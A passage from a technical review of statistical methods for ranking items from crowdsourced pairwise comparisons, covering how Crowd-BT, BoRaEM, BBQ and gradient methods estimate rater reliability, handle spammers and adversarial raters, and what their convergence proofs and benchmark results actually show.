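A single trusted rater can fix the sign however many adversaries there are. The analyst requires that rater's β to be positive, and the signs of the other raters follow from the overlap. The analyst could also be the trusted rater. Suppose the trusted rater chooses correctly 80% of the time and judges ten pairs that the fitted ranking orders with confidence. The chance that five or fewer answers are correct is about 3%, so ten answers usually show whether the ranking needs to be reversed.

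Gold pairs can do the same even if no rater answers them. A ranking that orders 90% of pairs correctly orders 90% incorrectly when reversed. Choosing the direction that agrees with most of five gold pairs would give the wrong sign less than 1% of the time if the ranking's errors on those pairs were independent. The true order of the gold pairs has to come from outside the crowd, because treating pairs as gold when most raters agree on them just makes the majority assumption again.

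Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that gold questions make little sense for open-ended tasks with several equally good answers, and may fail in peer grading, where students might collude to raise their grades. A student who grades strangers honestly but inflates friends' marks would pass a test that contains only strangers' work.

### What five gold pairs did for Crowd-BT

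Chen and colleagues show in a simulation how much the sign matters. They created 100 items with true scores between 1 and 100, drew 400 pairs at random and had 10 of 100 simulated raters judge each pair, for 4,000 judgements. They drew the raters' quality η from six beta distributions, which produced crowds ranging from mostly reliable to mostly adversarial.

They then compared the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with two versions of Crowd-BT. The first started by treating every rater as perfect, and the second started each rater's η at the fraction of five gold pairs that the rater answered correctly. The score is the share of item pairs that the final ranking orders correctly, so reversing a ranking changes a score of 0.109 to 0.891. The last column shows the reversed ranking's score for the version that started with every rater perfect.

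| Mean quality | Beta distribution | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, "all perfect" start | Crowd-BT, gold start | "All perfect" result, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | (10, 1) | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 0.833 | (5, 1) | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.082 |
| 0.667 | (2, 1) | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.131 |
| 0.500 | (2, 2) | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 | 0.151 |
| 0.333 | (1, 2) | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 | 0.891 |
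| 0.166 | (1, 5) | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

At a mean quality of 0.667, modelling the raters raised the score from 0.800 to 0.869, and the gold pairs made no difference. At 0.333, the "all perfect" start scored 0.109, far worse than a random order, while the gold start scored 0.897. The ranking that scored 0.109 was still informative, because reversing it would have given 0.891, almost as high as the gold start. At 0.166, the reversed ranking's score and the gold start's score are equal to three decimal places.

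The gold pairs therefore did little more than choose between two solutions that were almost mirror images. Doing so took 500 extra judgements, five from each of 100 raters. Five answers also measured individual raters poorly, because a rater with η = 1/3 gets at least three of the five right 21% of the time. Checking the finished ranking against a few gold pairs would have provided nearly all the benefit.

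In all six crowds, the "all perfect" version ended with a ranking in the same direction, correct or reversed, as the pooled Bradley–Terry fit. When the mean quality was 0.5, the pooled fit scored 0.542, so its ranking was only just in the correct direction, and another draw of raters from the same distribution could have reversed it.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when the program chose the comparisons itself. They report the normalised area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the run. At a mean quality of 0.333, a prior that assumed good raters gave values of 0.20 to 0.25, while a prior based on five gold pairs gave 0.79 to 0.83. At a mean quality of 0.5, even the gold prior gave values from 0.38 to 0.68, depending on the exploration weight. In the worst of these runs, the ranking must have been reversed much of the time.

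Each simulated rater chose the better item with probability η regardless of the gap between the two items, as in the pairwise Dawid–Skene model. Crowd-BT instead fits a model in which errors are more common on close pairs. The results show that Crowd-BT can work despite this mismatch, but not how well it detects adversaries whose error rates vary from pair to pair. A constant rate is the easiest case, because an adversary then reverses close and clear pairs equally often.

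### The sign in the BoRaEM experiments

In some simulations, Shejole and colleagues test their algorithm, BoRaEM, on crowds with no reliable majority. In one series, 500 workers compare 100 items, with each worker's β drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Adversaries are then as common as reliable workers and, on average, favor the wrong item as strongly as reliable workers favor the right one.

Only the starting values determine which group of raters BoRaEM treats as reliable. The prior favours neither group, and nor does the normalisation, which only centres the rewards and rescales them by a positive number. BoRaEM starts every reward at 0 and every β at 0.8. Shejole and colleagues call this a neutral assumption, but making every β positive amounts to trusting the majority. Their pseudocode updates β first, which would set every β to zero because the rewards are all zero, so the program presumably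 updates the rewards first. If so, it begins with a pooled fit, as Crowd-BT does.

The workers' β values sum to a negative number in half of all draws from this distribution. An algorithm that starts at 0.8 should therefore return a reversed ranking about half the time, and its average score should be close to a random order's. But Shejole and colleagues report high scores for BoRaEM over ten random seeds. If each seed produced a new set of workers, the chance that all ten sets had a positive sum is about 1 in 1,000.

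The paper's tests of different starting values raise the same doubt. On the face-comparison data, BoRaEM scores the same whether it starts from β or −β, which the paper attributes to the symmetry of the likelihood. But that symmetry implies that the second run reverses the first run's ranking, so by the paper's definition of accuracy, 79% would become 21%. Equal scores require a step that corrects the reversed ranking, and the paper doesn't describe one.

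Scoring each ranking or its reverse, whichever matched the true order better, would explain both results. In that case, the simulations with a balanced crowd show that BoRaEM can recover the order up to a reversal, but the scoring uses the true order to choose the direction. The problem is less serious when Shejole and colleagues add artificial spammers to real data, because spammers never make up more than 44.4% of the workers.

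### Why a reversed rater is as useful as a reliable one

A consistently adversarial rater is useful once an analyst knows the sign. Reversing all of that rater's answers loses no information, because the reversal can be undone. In the flip model, the reversed answers are equivalent to those of a rater with 1 − η_k in place of η_k. A rater who always reports the opposite of a Bradley–Terry outcome is therefore as informative as one who always reports it correctly.

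The Fisher information, which measures how much an answer improves the precision of an estimate, makes this exact. If the analyst knows η, one answer's information about the reward gap is proportional to

(2η − 1)² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the rater prefers i. Replacing η with 1 − η turns p into 1 − p and leaves the expression unchanged. At a gap of 1, an answer from a rater with η = 0.8 or η = 0.2 carries 31% as much information as one from a rater with η = 1 or η = 0. A spammer has η = 0.5, so the information is zero.

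In the Dawid–Skene model, the best way to combine answers about a pair is a weighted vote. Ma and colleagues give rater k, whose accuracy is q_k, the weight log(q_k/(1 − q_k)), which is 2.2 for an accuracy of 90%, 0 for a spammer and −2.2 for an accuracy of 10%. The negative weight reverses an adversary's vote, which makes it useful. A rater who has misread the instructions can be just as useful, and so can a sincere rater whose tastes are the reverse of everyone else's, though calling that rater adversarial would be misleading.

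### Adversaries who are not consistent

This picture depends on raters reversing all pairs in the same way. Suppose a rater judges easy pairs honestly but reverses close ones. The rater might behave like one with β = 1 when the reward gap is 4, choosing correctly 98% of the time, and like one with β = −1 when the gap is 1, choosing correctly only 27% of the time. If easy and close pairs are equally common, the best single value of β is about 0.53, even if the analyst knows the rewards.

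| Pairs | Actual share correct | Share predicted with β = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4 | 98% | 89% |
| Gap of 1 | 27% | 63% |

The model gives the rater's answers on close pairs a small positive weight, when it should reverse them. Ordinary gold pairs add to this problem because platforms tend to choose clear ones. In the face-comparison data, for example, the gold pairs showed people with large age differences. A selective adversary would pass such a test and could then give false answers on the pairs whose order is hardest to determine. Estimating β separately for easy and close pairs could reveal the change of sign, but only if enough honest raters have already established the order of the close pairs.

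Copying is harmful even without any intention to mislead. Suppose that A is right 80% of the time, while C and D are each right 60% of the time because D copies all of C's answers. A's skill is 0.6 and the other two have a skill of 0.2, so A's agreement rate minus disagreement rate is 0.12 with each of them. C and D always agree, so theirs is 1. The three-rater formula assumes independent errors and gives

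s_A² = 0.12 × 0.12/1 = 0.0144.

This implies an accuracy of 56% for A, the best rater, which is close to a spammer's accuracy. The same formula gives C and D an accuracy of 100%, even though their answers are copied.

An honest majority does not necessarily prevent this either. For example, three honest raters might each be right 70% of the time, with independent errors, while two colluders pick a random answer for each pair and both give it. An analyst could fit the Dawid–Skene model with the true accuracies, 70% for the honest raters and 50% for the colluders, or with 50% for the honest raters and 100% for the colluders. If both orders of each pair are equally likely beforehand, each pair that all five judge makes the second explanation about 1.9 times more probable relative to the first, on a geometric average. More data would strengthen the wrong conclusion, because under the model two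 raters can agree perfectly only if both are always right or both are always wrong.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) gives an algorithm whose estimates of workers' error probabilities converge to the true values as the data grow. It requires slightly more than half of the workers to follow the basic Dawid–Skene model. The rest may have error rates that vary from task to task and may collude perfectly.

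Any method that uses only the raters' answers reaches a natural limit when half the raters are adversarial. Suppose five honest raters are 80% accurate, and five adversaries answer as honest raters would if every correct answer were reversed. Swapping the two groups and reversing the correct answers leaves the probabilities of the observed answers unchanged, so no algorithm can determine which group is honest. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) argues that a method can tolerate more than half, though how many depends on what other information is available. It assumes that honest raters are better than chance and that adversaries, who may coordinate, cannot see the honest raters' answers.

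Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee does not carry over directly to rewards. In the temperature model, even an honest rater's accuracy varies with the reward gap, so an algorithm that assumes honest raters follow the Dawid–Skene model may fail to identify them as honest.

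## How are the parameters estimated, and what is guaranteed?

Most methods estimate the rewards and the raters' reliability by maximum likelihood, often with a prior or another correction added. In the temperature model, each comparison in which rater k chose item w over item l adds log σ(β_k(r_w − r_l)) to the log-likelihood. If the design identifies the parameters, then with unlimited data the likelihood is highest at the true values, up to shift, scale and sign. An optimizer may still stop at other values, because the likelihood can have several peaks.

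### Easy separately, hard together

A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs above the graph. Such a function has no separate peaks, so a program that keeps climbing approaches the maximum if there is one. The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards when β is fixed, because the log-odds are then linear in the rewards and log σ is concave. It is also concave in β when the rewards are fixed, for the same reason. Jin and colleagues prove both results for every noise distribution with a concave log density, including the Gumbel and normal distributions but not the Cauchy.

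The log-likelihood is not concave when the rewards and the raters' reliabilities both vary, because the model multiplies each rater's reliability β by the reward gap between the two items. Suppose one rater judges the same pair many times and prefers i to j in 73.1% of the judgements. Any values of β and the reward gap whose product is 1 fit these judgements best.

| β | Gap | Product | Average log-likelihood |
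|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.582 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.582 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.582 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | −0.582 |
| 2.125 | 2.125 | 4.5 | −1.225 |

The point (0, 0) lies halfway between (1, 1) and its reflection (−1, −1), but it fits worse than either. This problem remains when β must be positive, since the midpoint of (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) fits even worse.

The equally good solutions in the table are harmless because they differ only by the scale and reflection symmetries. Lower peaks in the likelihood are more serious. Suppose two groups of raters judge separate sets of items that have one item in common, and a single extra comparison crosses between the sets. If the program reverses the signs of one group's β values and the order of that group's items, only the crossing comparison is evidence against that solution. To reach the correct solution, the group's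 β values would have to pass through zero, where the model treats all their answers as coin tosses and the likelihood is far lower. An algorithm that only accepts increases in likelihood will therefore stay at the wrong solution.

The flip model is harder in one respect, because its log-likelihood can have several peaks in the rewards even when the analyst knows every η. For a rater with η = 0.9, the log probability of an answer always lies between log 0.1 and log 0.9, however large the reward gap, and a function that is bounded along a whole line cannot be concave unless it is constant. With the rewards fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in η.

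### Crowd-BT: alternating optimisation

Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT by maximising

log-likelihood + λ Σ_i [log σ(r_0 − r_i) + log σ(r_i − r_0)].

The sum represents the virtual item described earlier, with its reward fixed at r_0. The weight λ sets how much this item's one win and one loss against each real item count. The sum falls without limit as any r_i moves away from r_0 in either direction, and the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so the maximum always lies at finite rewards. Fixing r_0 also removes the freedom to add the same constant to every reward.

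The choice of λ matters most for items that have only won or only lost. Suppose an item has won all five of its comparisons, all judged by a perfect rater, and the opponent's reward is fixed at r_0 = 0. The item's estimated reward is then log((5 + λ)/λ), which is 3.93 for λ = 0.1, 1.79 for λ = 1 and 0.41 for λ = 10. Chen and colleagues try values across this range and suggest tuning λ on gold pairs. Jin and colleagues, who use the same method on real data, point out that without gold pairs there is nothing to tune λ against. The virtual item also pulls all rewards closer together. In the flip model this affects the estimated η values too, because the evidence that separates η from the scale of the reward is weak.

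The program starts η at one of the two values described earlier, 1 or accuracy on gold pairs, and then alternates between two steps. First, it holds η fixed and improves the rewards with limited-memory BFGS, an optimization method that estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients. Then it holds the rewards fixed and improves η with Newton's method, keeping every value between 0 and 1. It repeats both steps until the objective stops rising.

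If each step raises the objective, the alternation cannot end with a worse fit than it began with. No stronger guarantee holds in general, and Chen and colleagues warn that the method can get stuck at a local maximum. They prefer starting at η = 1 to the usual remedy of many random starts.

### Gradient descent on rewards and β

Jin and colleagues replace full optimisation in each step with a small move along the gradient. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to an observed choice of w over l by rater k, so 1 − p measures how surprising the choice was. In each round, the comparison raises r_w and lowers r_l by an amount proportional to β_k(1 − p), and it changes β_k by an amount proportional to (r_w − r_l)(1 − p). With β_k = 1 and a current gap of 1, a choice of the better item raises β_k by 0.269 times the step size, and a choice of the worse item lowers it by 0.731 times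 the step size. The program adds up these changes over all comparisons, then centres the rewards at zero. Jin and colleagues call the method alternating gradient descent, although both updates in a round start from the previous round's values.

Their theorem concerns local linear convergence. "Local" means that the program must start close to the true values, and "linear" that the bound on the squared error shrinks by a constant factor in every round. It shrinks until it reaches a floor, the statistical error, which is of order

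n² log(mn²)/(mk).

Here k is the number of comparisons each rater makes, which the theorem assumes is the same for all raters, so the total is N = mk. The bound applies to the sum of squared errors over the n rewards and m values of β. Dividing by n bounds the mean squared error per reward at order n log(mn²)/N, which approaches zero only if the number of comparisons per item grows faster than log(mn²). With one rater, the order matches the best earlier bound for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

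The theorem requires the starting point to be within half the smallest β of the true values, with the distance taken over all items and raters together. In one of the simulations, three raters have β = 10 and six have β = 0.25, and the program starts with every β at 1. That start is 15.7 away from the true values in β alone, while the theorem allows at most 0.125. Jin and colleagues leave a provably good starting method to future work.

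A more basic difficulty is that the algorithm never fixes the scale. Because of the scale symmetry, slightly larger rewards with correspondingly smaller β values could equally be the true ones, and a starting point close to one set is also close to the other. With enough data, the theorem would require the algorithm to converge to both, so the theorem's conditions cannot hold in the temperature model. They require the curvature of the likelihood in r and in β to outweigh the interaction between the two, but the likelihood is flat along the direction of the scale symmetry.

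The constants show the same problem. For Gumbel noise, the condition on the largest reward can be met only with more than 400,000 raters per item, even in the most favourable case, while the simulations have 9 raters and 20 items. That figure relies on a bound on the curvature in β that mistakenly omits a factor of 1/m, which appears in the second derivatives used to derive the bound. With the factor restored, no number of raters is enough to meet the condition.

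The slip also makes the stated rate for β too fast. If each rater makes one comparison and the number of raters grows, the bound implies that the average error in β goes to zero, but nobody can learn a rater's reliability from a single answer. The proof doesn't establish the rate for the rewards, though that rate is plausible and a proof with a fixed scale might establish it.

The algorithm still works. Jin and colleagues report that the error in their simulations falls at a steady rate and then levels off, as the theorem predicts. The starting values determine the scale of the estimates, because gradient descent with small steps of equal size for both sets of parameters keeps Σβ_k² − Σr_i² almost constant. If nine raters start at β = 1 and all rewards start equal, the difference stays at about 9. If the true rewards in the example are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then even with perfect data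 the program would return β values of about 3.1 and 0.08 instead of 10 and 0.25, and rewards that span 3.25 instead of 1.

### BoRaEM: replacing the logistic curve by a quadratic

Shejole and colleagues avoid step sizes altogether. Write x = β_k(r_w − r_l) for the log-odds of an observed choice. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, uses an identity that Polson, Scott and Windle published in 2013:

σ(x) = ½ e^(x/2) E[e^(−ωx²/2)],

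where the average E is over a random variable ω with a Pólya–Gamma distribution. If the program knew the value of ω for a comparison, the log-likelihood would be x/2 − ωx²/2 plus a constant. That is a quadratic in x, and quadratics are easy to maximise. Since it doesn't know ω, the program uses expectation–maximisation and substitutes the mean of ω under the current parameters. One round has four steps.

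1. For every comparison, compute the weight κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x) from the current log-odds. Its limit at x = 0 is 1/4.
2. With the rewards fixed, set β_k = Σd/(2Σκd²), where the sums run over rater k's comparisons and d = r_w − r_l is the current gap between the chosen and the rejected item.
3. With β fixed, solve a system of linear equations for the rewards, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
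4. Centre and rescale the rewards and adjust every β to match, which is the normalisation described earlier.

The linear system has one equation for each item j:

Σ β²κ(r_j − r_opponent) = ½(Σ β over comparisons j won − Σ β over comparisons j lost).

The sum on the left runs over all of j's comparisons, each with the β of the rater who made it. The right side is j's net wins, with each comparison weighted by its rater's β, so a win awarded by an adversary, whose β is negative, counts as a loss. The rewards are unique after centring if the comparisons by raters with nonzero β connect all the items.

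Completing the square shows that the program fits the log-odds by weighted least squares, with weight κ and a target of 1/(2κ) for each observed choice. At x = 0, the weight is 0.25 and the target is 2. At x = 4, the weight is 0.12 and the target is 4.1. The target always exceeds the current x, so each comparison pulls the fit toward making its own outcome more probable, but only slightly once the model already gives that outcome a high probability.

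For example, take a rater with three comparisons and a current β of 1. The rater chose the better item in two pairs, with gaps of 1 and 2, and the worse item in a third pair, with a gap of 1, so d is 1, 2 and −1. The weights κ are 0.231, 0.190 and 0.231. The sum of d is 2 and the sum of κd² is 1.224, so the new β is 2/2.448, or 0.82. If the rewards stay fixed, further rounds bring β to its maximum-likelihood value of 0.76.

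The closed-form updates make the method fast. On the face-comparison data, Shejole and colleagues report runtimes of 7 seconds for BoRaEM, 83 seconds for their version of the gradient method, and 138 seconds for Crowd-BT.

### What BoRaEM's theory proves

The convergence analysis starts by arranging the products β_k r_i in a matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each item. This matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards. A comparison measures the difference between two entries in a row. Steps 2 and 3 above, together called the M-step, search for the rank-one matrix whose within-row differences best match the least-squares targets.

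The M-step's objective is quadratic in r alone and in β alone, but it is not jointly convex, so it can have local minima. Shejole and colleagues use a result for such problems from Park and colleagues (2017). It requires a restricted isometry condition, under which the suitably scaled sum of squared measurements of every low-rank matrix is within 0.5% of the sum of its squared entries. If this condition holds, every local minimum of the M-step is close to the global one. The distance between them depends on how well a rank-one matrix can match the targets, and it is zero if an exact match is possible.

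The paper then relies on the standard theory of EM, which says that each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and that the parameters converge to a stationary point. A stationary point, where the likelihood is flat to first order, may be the highest peak, a lower peak or a saddle. The point where all rewards and all β values are zero is also stationary. The theory therefore does not show that BoRaEM recovers the true parameters, even with unlimited data. The near-global minimum in the theorem is a minimum of the current round's quadratic approximation, so the algorithm can solve every round perfectly and still converge to a lower peak of the likelihood.

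The borrowed bound is also loose when answers are noisy. It is about 417 times the ratio of the size of the part of the target matrix that rank one cannot capture to the size of the part that it can. Every observed choice has a positive target, even a choice of the worse item, so if two reliable raters disagree about a pair, no rank-one matrix with a positive β for both can match both targets.

The next question is whether real data meet the restricted isometry condition. The paper's lemma asks for

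N ≥ C · mn/δ² · ln(2/ε)

comparisons, where ε is the permitted chance of failure and δ the permitted random deviation. The face data have 4,091 raters and 9,150 items, which makes 37.4 million combinations of a rater and an item, and they contain 250,249 comparisons, or one for every 150 combinations. This comparison settles nothing until the constants are known, since a small enough C could make up the difference. The proof gives a C of about 10. It also uses up most of the 0.5% tolerance on variation in the weights κ, which leaves at most 0.0017 for δ. With a 5% chance of failure, the lemma needs about 13 million comparisons for each combination of a rater and an item. The face data fall short by a factor of about two billion.

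Other assumptions are just as restrictive. To keep the weights κ nearly equal, the theorem limits the rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1 and β to between −1 and 1. No log-odds can then exceed 0.2, so even the best rater, judging the best item against the worst, chooses correctly only 55% of the time. The theorem also assumes that no rater's comparison graph contains a cycle. But if raters judge as many randomly drawn pairs as the lemma requires, cycles are practically certain, so the two requirements can almost never be met together.

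A better proof could improve the constants, but crowd data would still not satisfy the condition. The lemma's proof covers one fixed matrix at a time, while the theorem requires the condition to hold for all low-rank matrices at once. Suppose rater k has never judged items i and j. A matrix that is zero except for a 1 and a −1 in k's row for those two items has rank one, but every measurement of it is zero, so the condition fails. The condition can hold only if every rater judges all the items or all but one. In the face data, the average rater made 61 comparisons and so saw at most 122 of the 9,150 faces.

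Identification requires far less, since the rank condition for the temperature model needs 13,239 independent comparisons for these numbers of raters and items. The data contain about 19 times as many comparisons in total, so they may well be sufficient to identify the parameters, but nobody has proved that BoRaEM always finds them.

The program also differs from the algorithm in the theory by adding a small penalty on the rewards and a normal prior on β. The rescaling in step 4 leaves the likelihood unchanged but changes the prior probability of the β values, so the guarantee that each round improves the objective does not automatically carry over.

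### Raters with few comparisons

Step 2 sets no upper limit on β, so the prior is needed to keep the estimate finite. Suppose a rater compares three pairs, with gaps of 1, 2 and 1, and chooses the better item each time. A larger β makes all three answers more probable, so no finite value maximises the likelihood. Without the prior, BoRaEM would raise this rater's β in every round, starting with an increase from 1 to 1.6, and the reported value would depend on when the program stopped. If all three answers went against the ranking, β would tend to minus infinity.

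Raters who agree with the ranking on every comparison are common in crowd data. A spammer who makes three comparisons has a 12.5% chance of agreeing on all of them, and a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of agreeing on all of 20. A rater with a single comparison has an infinite reliability estimate unless the two items have exactly equal rewards.

Overestimating β also distorts the reward estimates. If the order of two items is reversed but the gap between their rewards stays the same, the log-likelihood of an answer that favoured the old order falls by β times the gap. For a gap of 0.5 and β = 20, the loss is 10, as much as for twenty answers from raters with β = 1. A spammer who happened to agree three times could in effect prevent the fit from reversing those pairs. The flip model is less vulnerable to this because η cannot exceed 1. The rater with three agreeing answers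 gets η = 1, which is overconfident but gives the rater no more influence than any other Bradley–Terry rater.

The zero-centred normal prior of Shejole and colleagues keeps the estimate finite. With standard deviation s, which is 1 by default, it changes the update to

β_k = ½Σd/(Σκd² + 1/s²).

The extra term in the denominator has a large effect when the rater has made few comparisons and almost none when the rater has made many. The next table compares this prior with one centred on a moderately reliable rater. The rewards are fixed, and the reward gaps of 1, 2 and 1 repeat in the longer records. Any rater who disagrees with the ranking does so on half of the pairs with a gap of 1.

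| Comparisons | Against the ranking | Maximum likelihood | Prior: mean 0, s = 1 | Prior: mean 1, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | infinite | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 0 | infinite | 2.70 | 2.16 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

If the prior on β has a mean of 0, it treats an unknown worker as a probable spammer. This is cautious, but it undervalues new workers when most of the crowd is good. With partial pooling, the analyst instead fixes the unit of reward, then estimates the prior's mean and spread from the whole crowd. Each worker's estimate becomes a compromise between their own answers and the crowd's average. The estimate for a worker with three comparisons stays near the average, while the estimate for one with hundreds depends almost entirely on their own answers. The method works less well if the crowd consists of distinct types, such as careful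 workers and spammers, because few workers are then close to the average.

### Closed-form updates with priors on both sides

Aczel and colleagues build priors into their model, BBQ, first released in October 2025, in which q_k is the probability that rater k follows Bradley–Terry instead of guessing. The hidden variable in their EM algorithm is whether a given answer was a real judgement. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the reported answer, the probability that the answer was a real judgement is

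v = q_k p/(q_k p + (1 − q_k)/2).

For a rater with q = 0.8 and a pair with a gap of 1, v is 0.85 if the rater chose the better item. It is still 0.68 if the rater chose the worse one, because that is common when the gap is small. If the gap is 4, choosing the worse item gives a v of 0.13, so the answer gets little weight.

The program then updates each rater's quality, using a beta prior with parameters a and b:

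q_k = (sum of v over the rater's answers + a − 1)/(number of answers + a + b − 2).

The prior acts like a − 1 extra real judgements and b − 1 extra coin tosses. Without a prior, the rater with three agreeing answers would get q = 1. With a = b = 2, the estimate is 0.64, and it would be 0.96 if the rater had given sixty such answers.

The rewards have a similar update. Each item's strength e^(r_i) has a gamma prior with shape g and rate h, and its new value is

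e^(r_i) = (weighted wins of i + g − 1)/(Σ_j weighted comparisons of i and j/(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) + h),

where each comparison has its v as weight and the right side uses the old strengths. If g is above 1 and h above 0, an item that has won or lost every comparison still has a finite reward, so the prior takes over the role of Crowd-BT's virtual item. It also fixes the shift.

Each round of the algorithm raises the posterior probability or leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm converges to a stationary point. Aczel and colleagues contrast this with gradient-based methods, which they say have no guarantee of convergence. This is an advantage over gradient methods with fixed step sizes, which can overshoot. The advantage is smaller over Crowd-BT's alternation, which can also ensure that no step lowers the objective. Neither this algorithm nor Crowd-BT is guaranteed to find the global maximum.

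BBQ has no adversaries, because q cannot be negative. It treats a rater who reverses every answer as a spammer, with q near 0.

### What a prior cannot supply

A finite estimate can seem more certain than it is. The estimate of 0.88 for the rater with three agreeing answers has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.72, compared with 1 under the prior, so it still depends mostly on the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation to 2 raises the estimate to 1.62. For the rater with 60 comparisons and 20 disagreements, the same change raises the estimate only from 0.72 to 0.75. The prior affects the estimate less as a rater makes more comparisons.

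The prior's influence on the scale and the sign never fades, because the data cannot confirm the values it selects. The reported uncertainty can hide this. A standard deviation calculated around one peak of the posterior leaves out the reflected peak, and a narrow prior makes the scale look precisely estimated.

Refitting the model with a different prior shows which results depend on the prior. With plenty of data, the ratios between raters' β values and between reward gaps should stay nearly the same, while the overall level and sign of the β values will change with the prior.

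## Does modelling reliability improve the ranking in practice?

Adding rater parameters usually improves the ranking, but the size of the improvement depends on the crowd. It can be only 0.2 percentage points if the platform has already screened the raters, but it can make an otherwise useless ranking useful when many raters reverse their answers.

### Face ages and reading levels

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on the face-comparison data, where the true order comes from the people's actual ages, and on a version of the reading-difficulty data, where it comes from standard reading levels.

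| | Face age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Raters | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Comparisons per rater | 61 | 19 |
| Appearances per item | 55 | 50 |

The next table gives each method's accuracy, the share of item pairs it ranks in the correct order. The two gradient methods are from Jin and colleagues.

| Method | Rater parameters | Face age | Reading difficulty |
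|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | none | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | attention and layout bias | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | flip probability | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Gradient method, normal noise | β | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Gradient method, logistic | β | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | β | 79.21% | 69.59% |

BoRaEM corrects about 1% of the pairs that Bradley–Terry gets wrong on the face data, and Crowd-BT corrects about 6% of those it gets wrong on the reading data. BoRaEM and the logistic gradient method fit the same model and differ by at most 0.06 points, so the choice of algorithm mattered much less than modelling the raters.

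Modelling reliability could improve the ranking only a little on the face data, because the collectors had already removed raters who failed gold pairs with large age differences, and a reliability parameter would have discounted those raters' answers anyway. Weighting raters probably also can't correct the errors that arise because a photograph shows only how old someone looks. A 40-year-old who looks 50 will be ranked too old even if every rater is careful.

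Shejole and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on the reading data to the small size of the collection and the subjectivity of the task. Subjectivity is the more plausible explanation. Size is a weak one, because each passage appears in about 50 comparisons, nearly as many as each face.

The 2013 results for Crowd-BT on a slightly larger version of the reading data were similar. Chen and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 0.698, against 0.682 for Bradley–Terry. Crowd-BT led by about 1.6 points for λ, the weight of the virtual item, between 0.1 and 1, and by less than a point at λ = 10 and 50. Volkovs and Zemel's model, which describes raters by a variance, reached 0.686. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting Bradley–Terry lowered accuracy to 0.670. Thirteen years later, Crowd-BT was still the best method on these data, and it still led Bradley–Terry by less than two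 points.

A third analysis of the reading data reaches a different conclusion about which rater model is best. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, report Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Model | Tau in Shejole and colleagues | Tau in Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
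| Bradley–Terry | 0.341 | 0.340 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.378 | 0.354 |
| Temperature, logistic, gradient method | 0.369 | 0.375 |

Xie and colleagues describe the comparisons both as made by the 624 workers and as simulated, but the nearly identical Bradley–Terry scores suggest that the workers made them. Crowd-BT and the temperature model beat Bradley–Terry in both studies, but a different one of the two comes first in each, so the reading data do not show whether flips or noisy perception describes these workers better.

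Xie and colleagues then combine the workers' ranking with scores from a predictive model, which they trained on part of the true reading levels with noise added. They use isotonic regression, which changes the predictive scores as little as possible until none contradicts the workers' ranking. It averages scores that are in the wrong order, which produces ties. The predictive scores alone have a tau of 0.399. Adjusting them to the temperature model's ranking raises tau to 0.410, but adjusting them to the Bradley–Terry ranking lowers it to 0.373. Not every rater model helps. Adjusting to Crowd-BT's ranking leaves tau at 0.399, and adjusting to the ranking from a flip model with normal noise lowers it to 0.372.

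The adjusted scores never reverse the workers' ranking of two items, so any difference in tau between the two comes from pairs that the adjusted scores leave tied.

### Adding spammers to a screened crowd

Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data to find out what screening had hidden. They used random choosers, workers who always pick the same side of the screen, and adversaries who reverse the order. A further condition mixed the three equally. The number of spammers rose from 10% to 80% of the number of real raters, so at most 44.4% of the final crowd were spammers. Each spammer made as many comparisons as the average real rater. The scores are averages over ten random draws of spammers and ten random starting points.

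The Bradley–Terry ranking became much worse as the share of spammers rose. BoRaEM and the two gradient methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. The paper describes FactorBT inconsistently, in one place as close to Crowd-BT and in another as one of the methods that degrade. FactorBT cannot represent raters who reverse comparisons, so it should at least have trouble with the adversaries. The methods with a reliability parameter were also much more robust than Bradley–Terry on the reading data.

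A rough calculation shows how much the type of spammer matters. For items of similar reward, the information in a pooled set of answers is proportional to the number of answers times the square of the average β. If the analyst knows every β and weights the answers accordingly, the information is proportional to the number of answers times the average of β². Suppose the real raters all have β = 1, the adversaries have β = −1 and the other spammers have β = 0. The table compares the information after adding 44.4% spammers with that in the original answers.

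| Spammers added | Pooled fit | Fit with known β |
|---|---|---|
| Random or always the same side | 56% | 100% |
| Equal mixture of the three types | 30% | 127% |
| Reversing | 2% | 180% |

Annotators who choose at random harm the pooled fit as much as losing 44% of its data would, and adversaries harm it as much as losing nearly all of it. When the adversaries are known, their answers improve the fit because they can be reversed.

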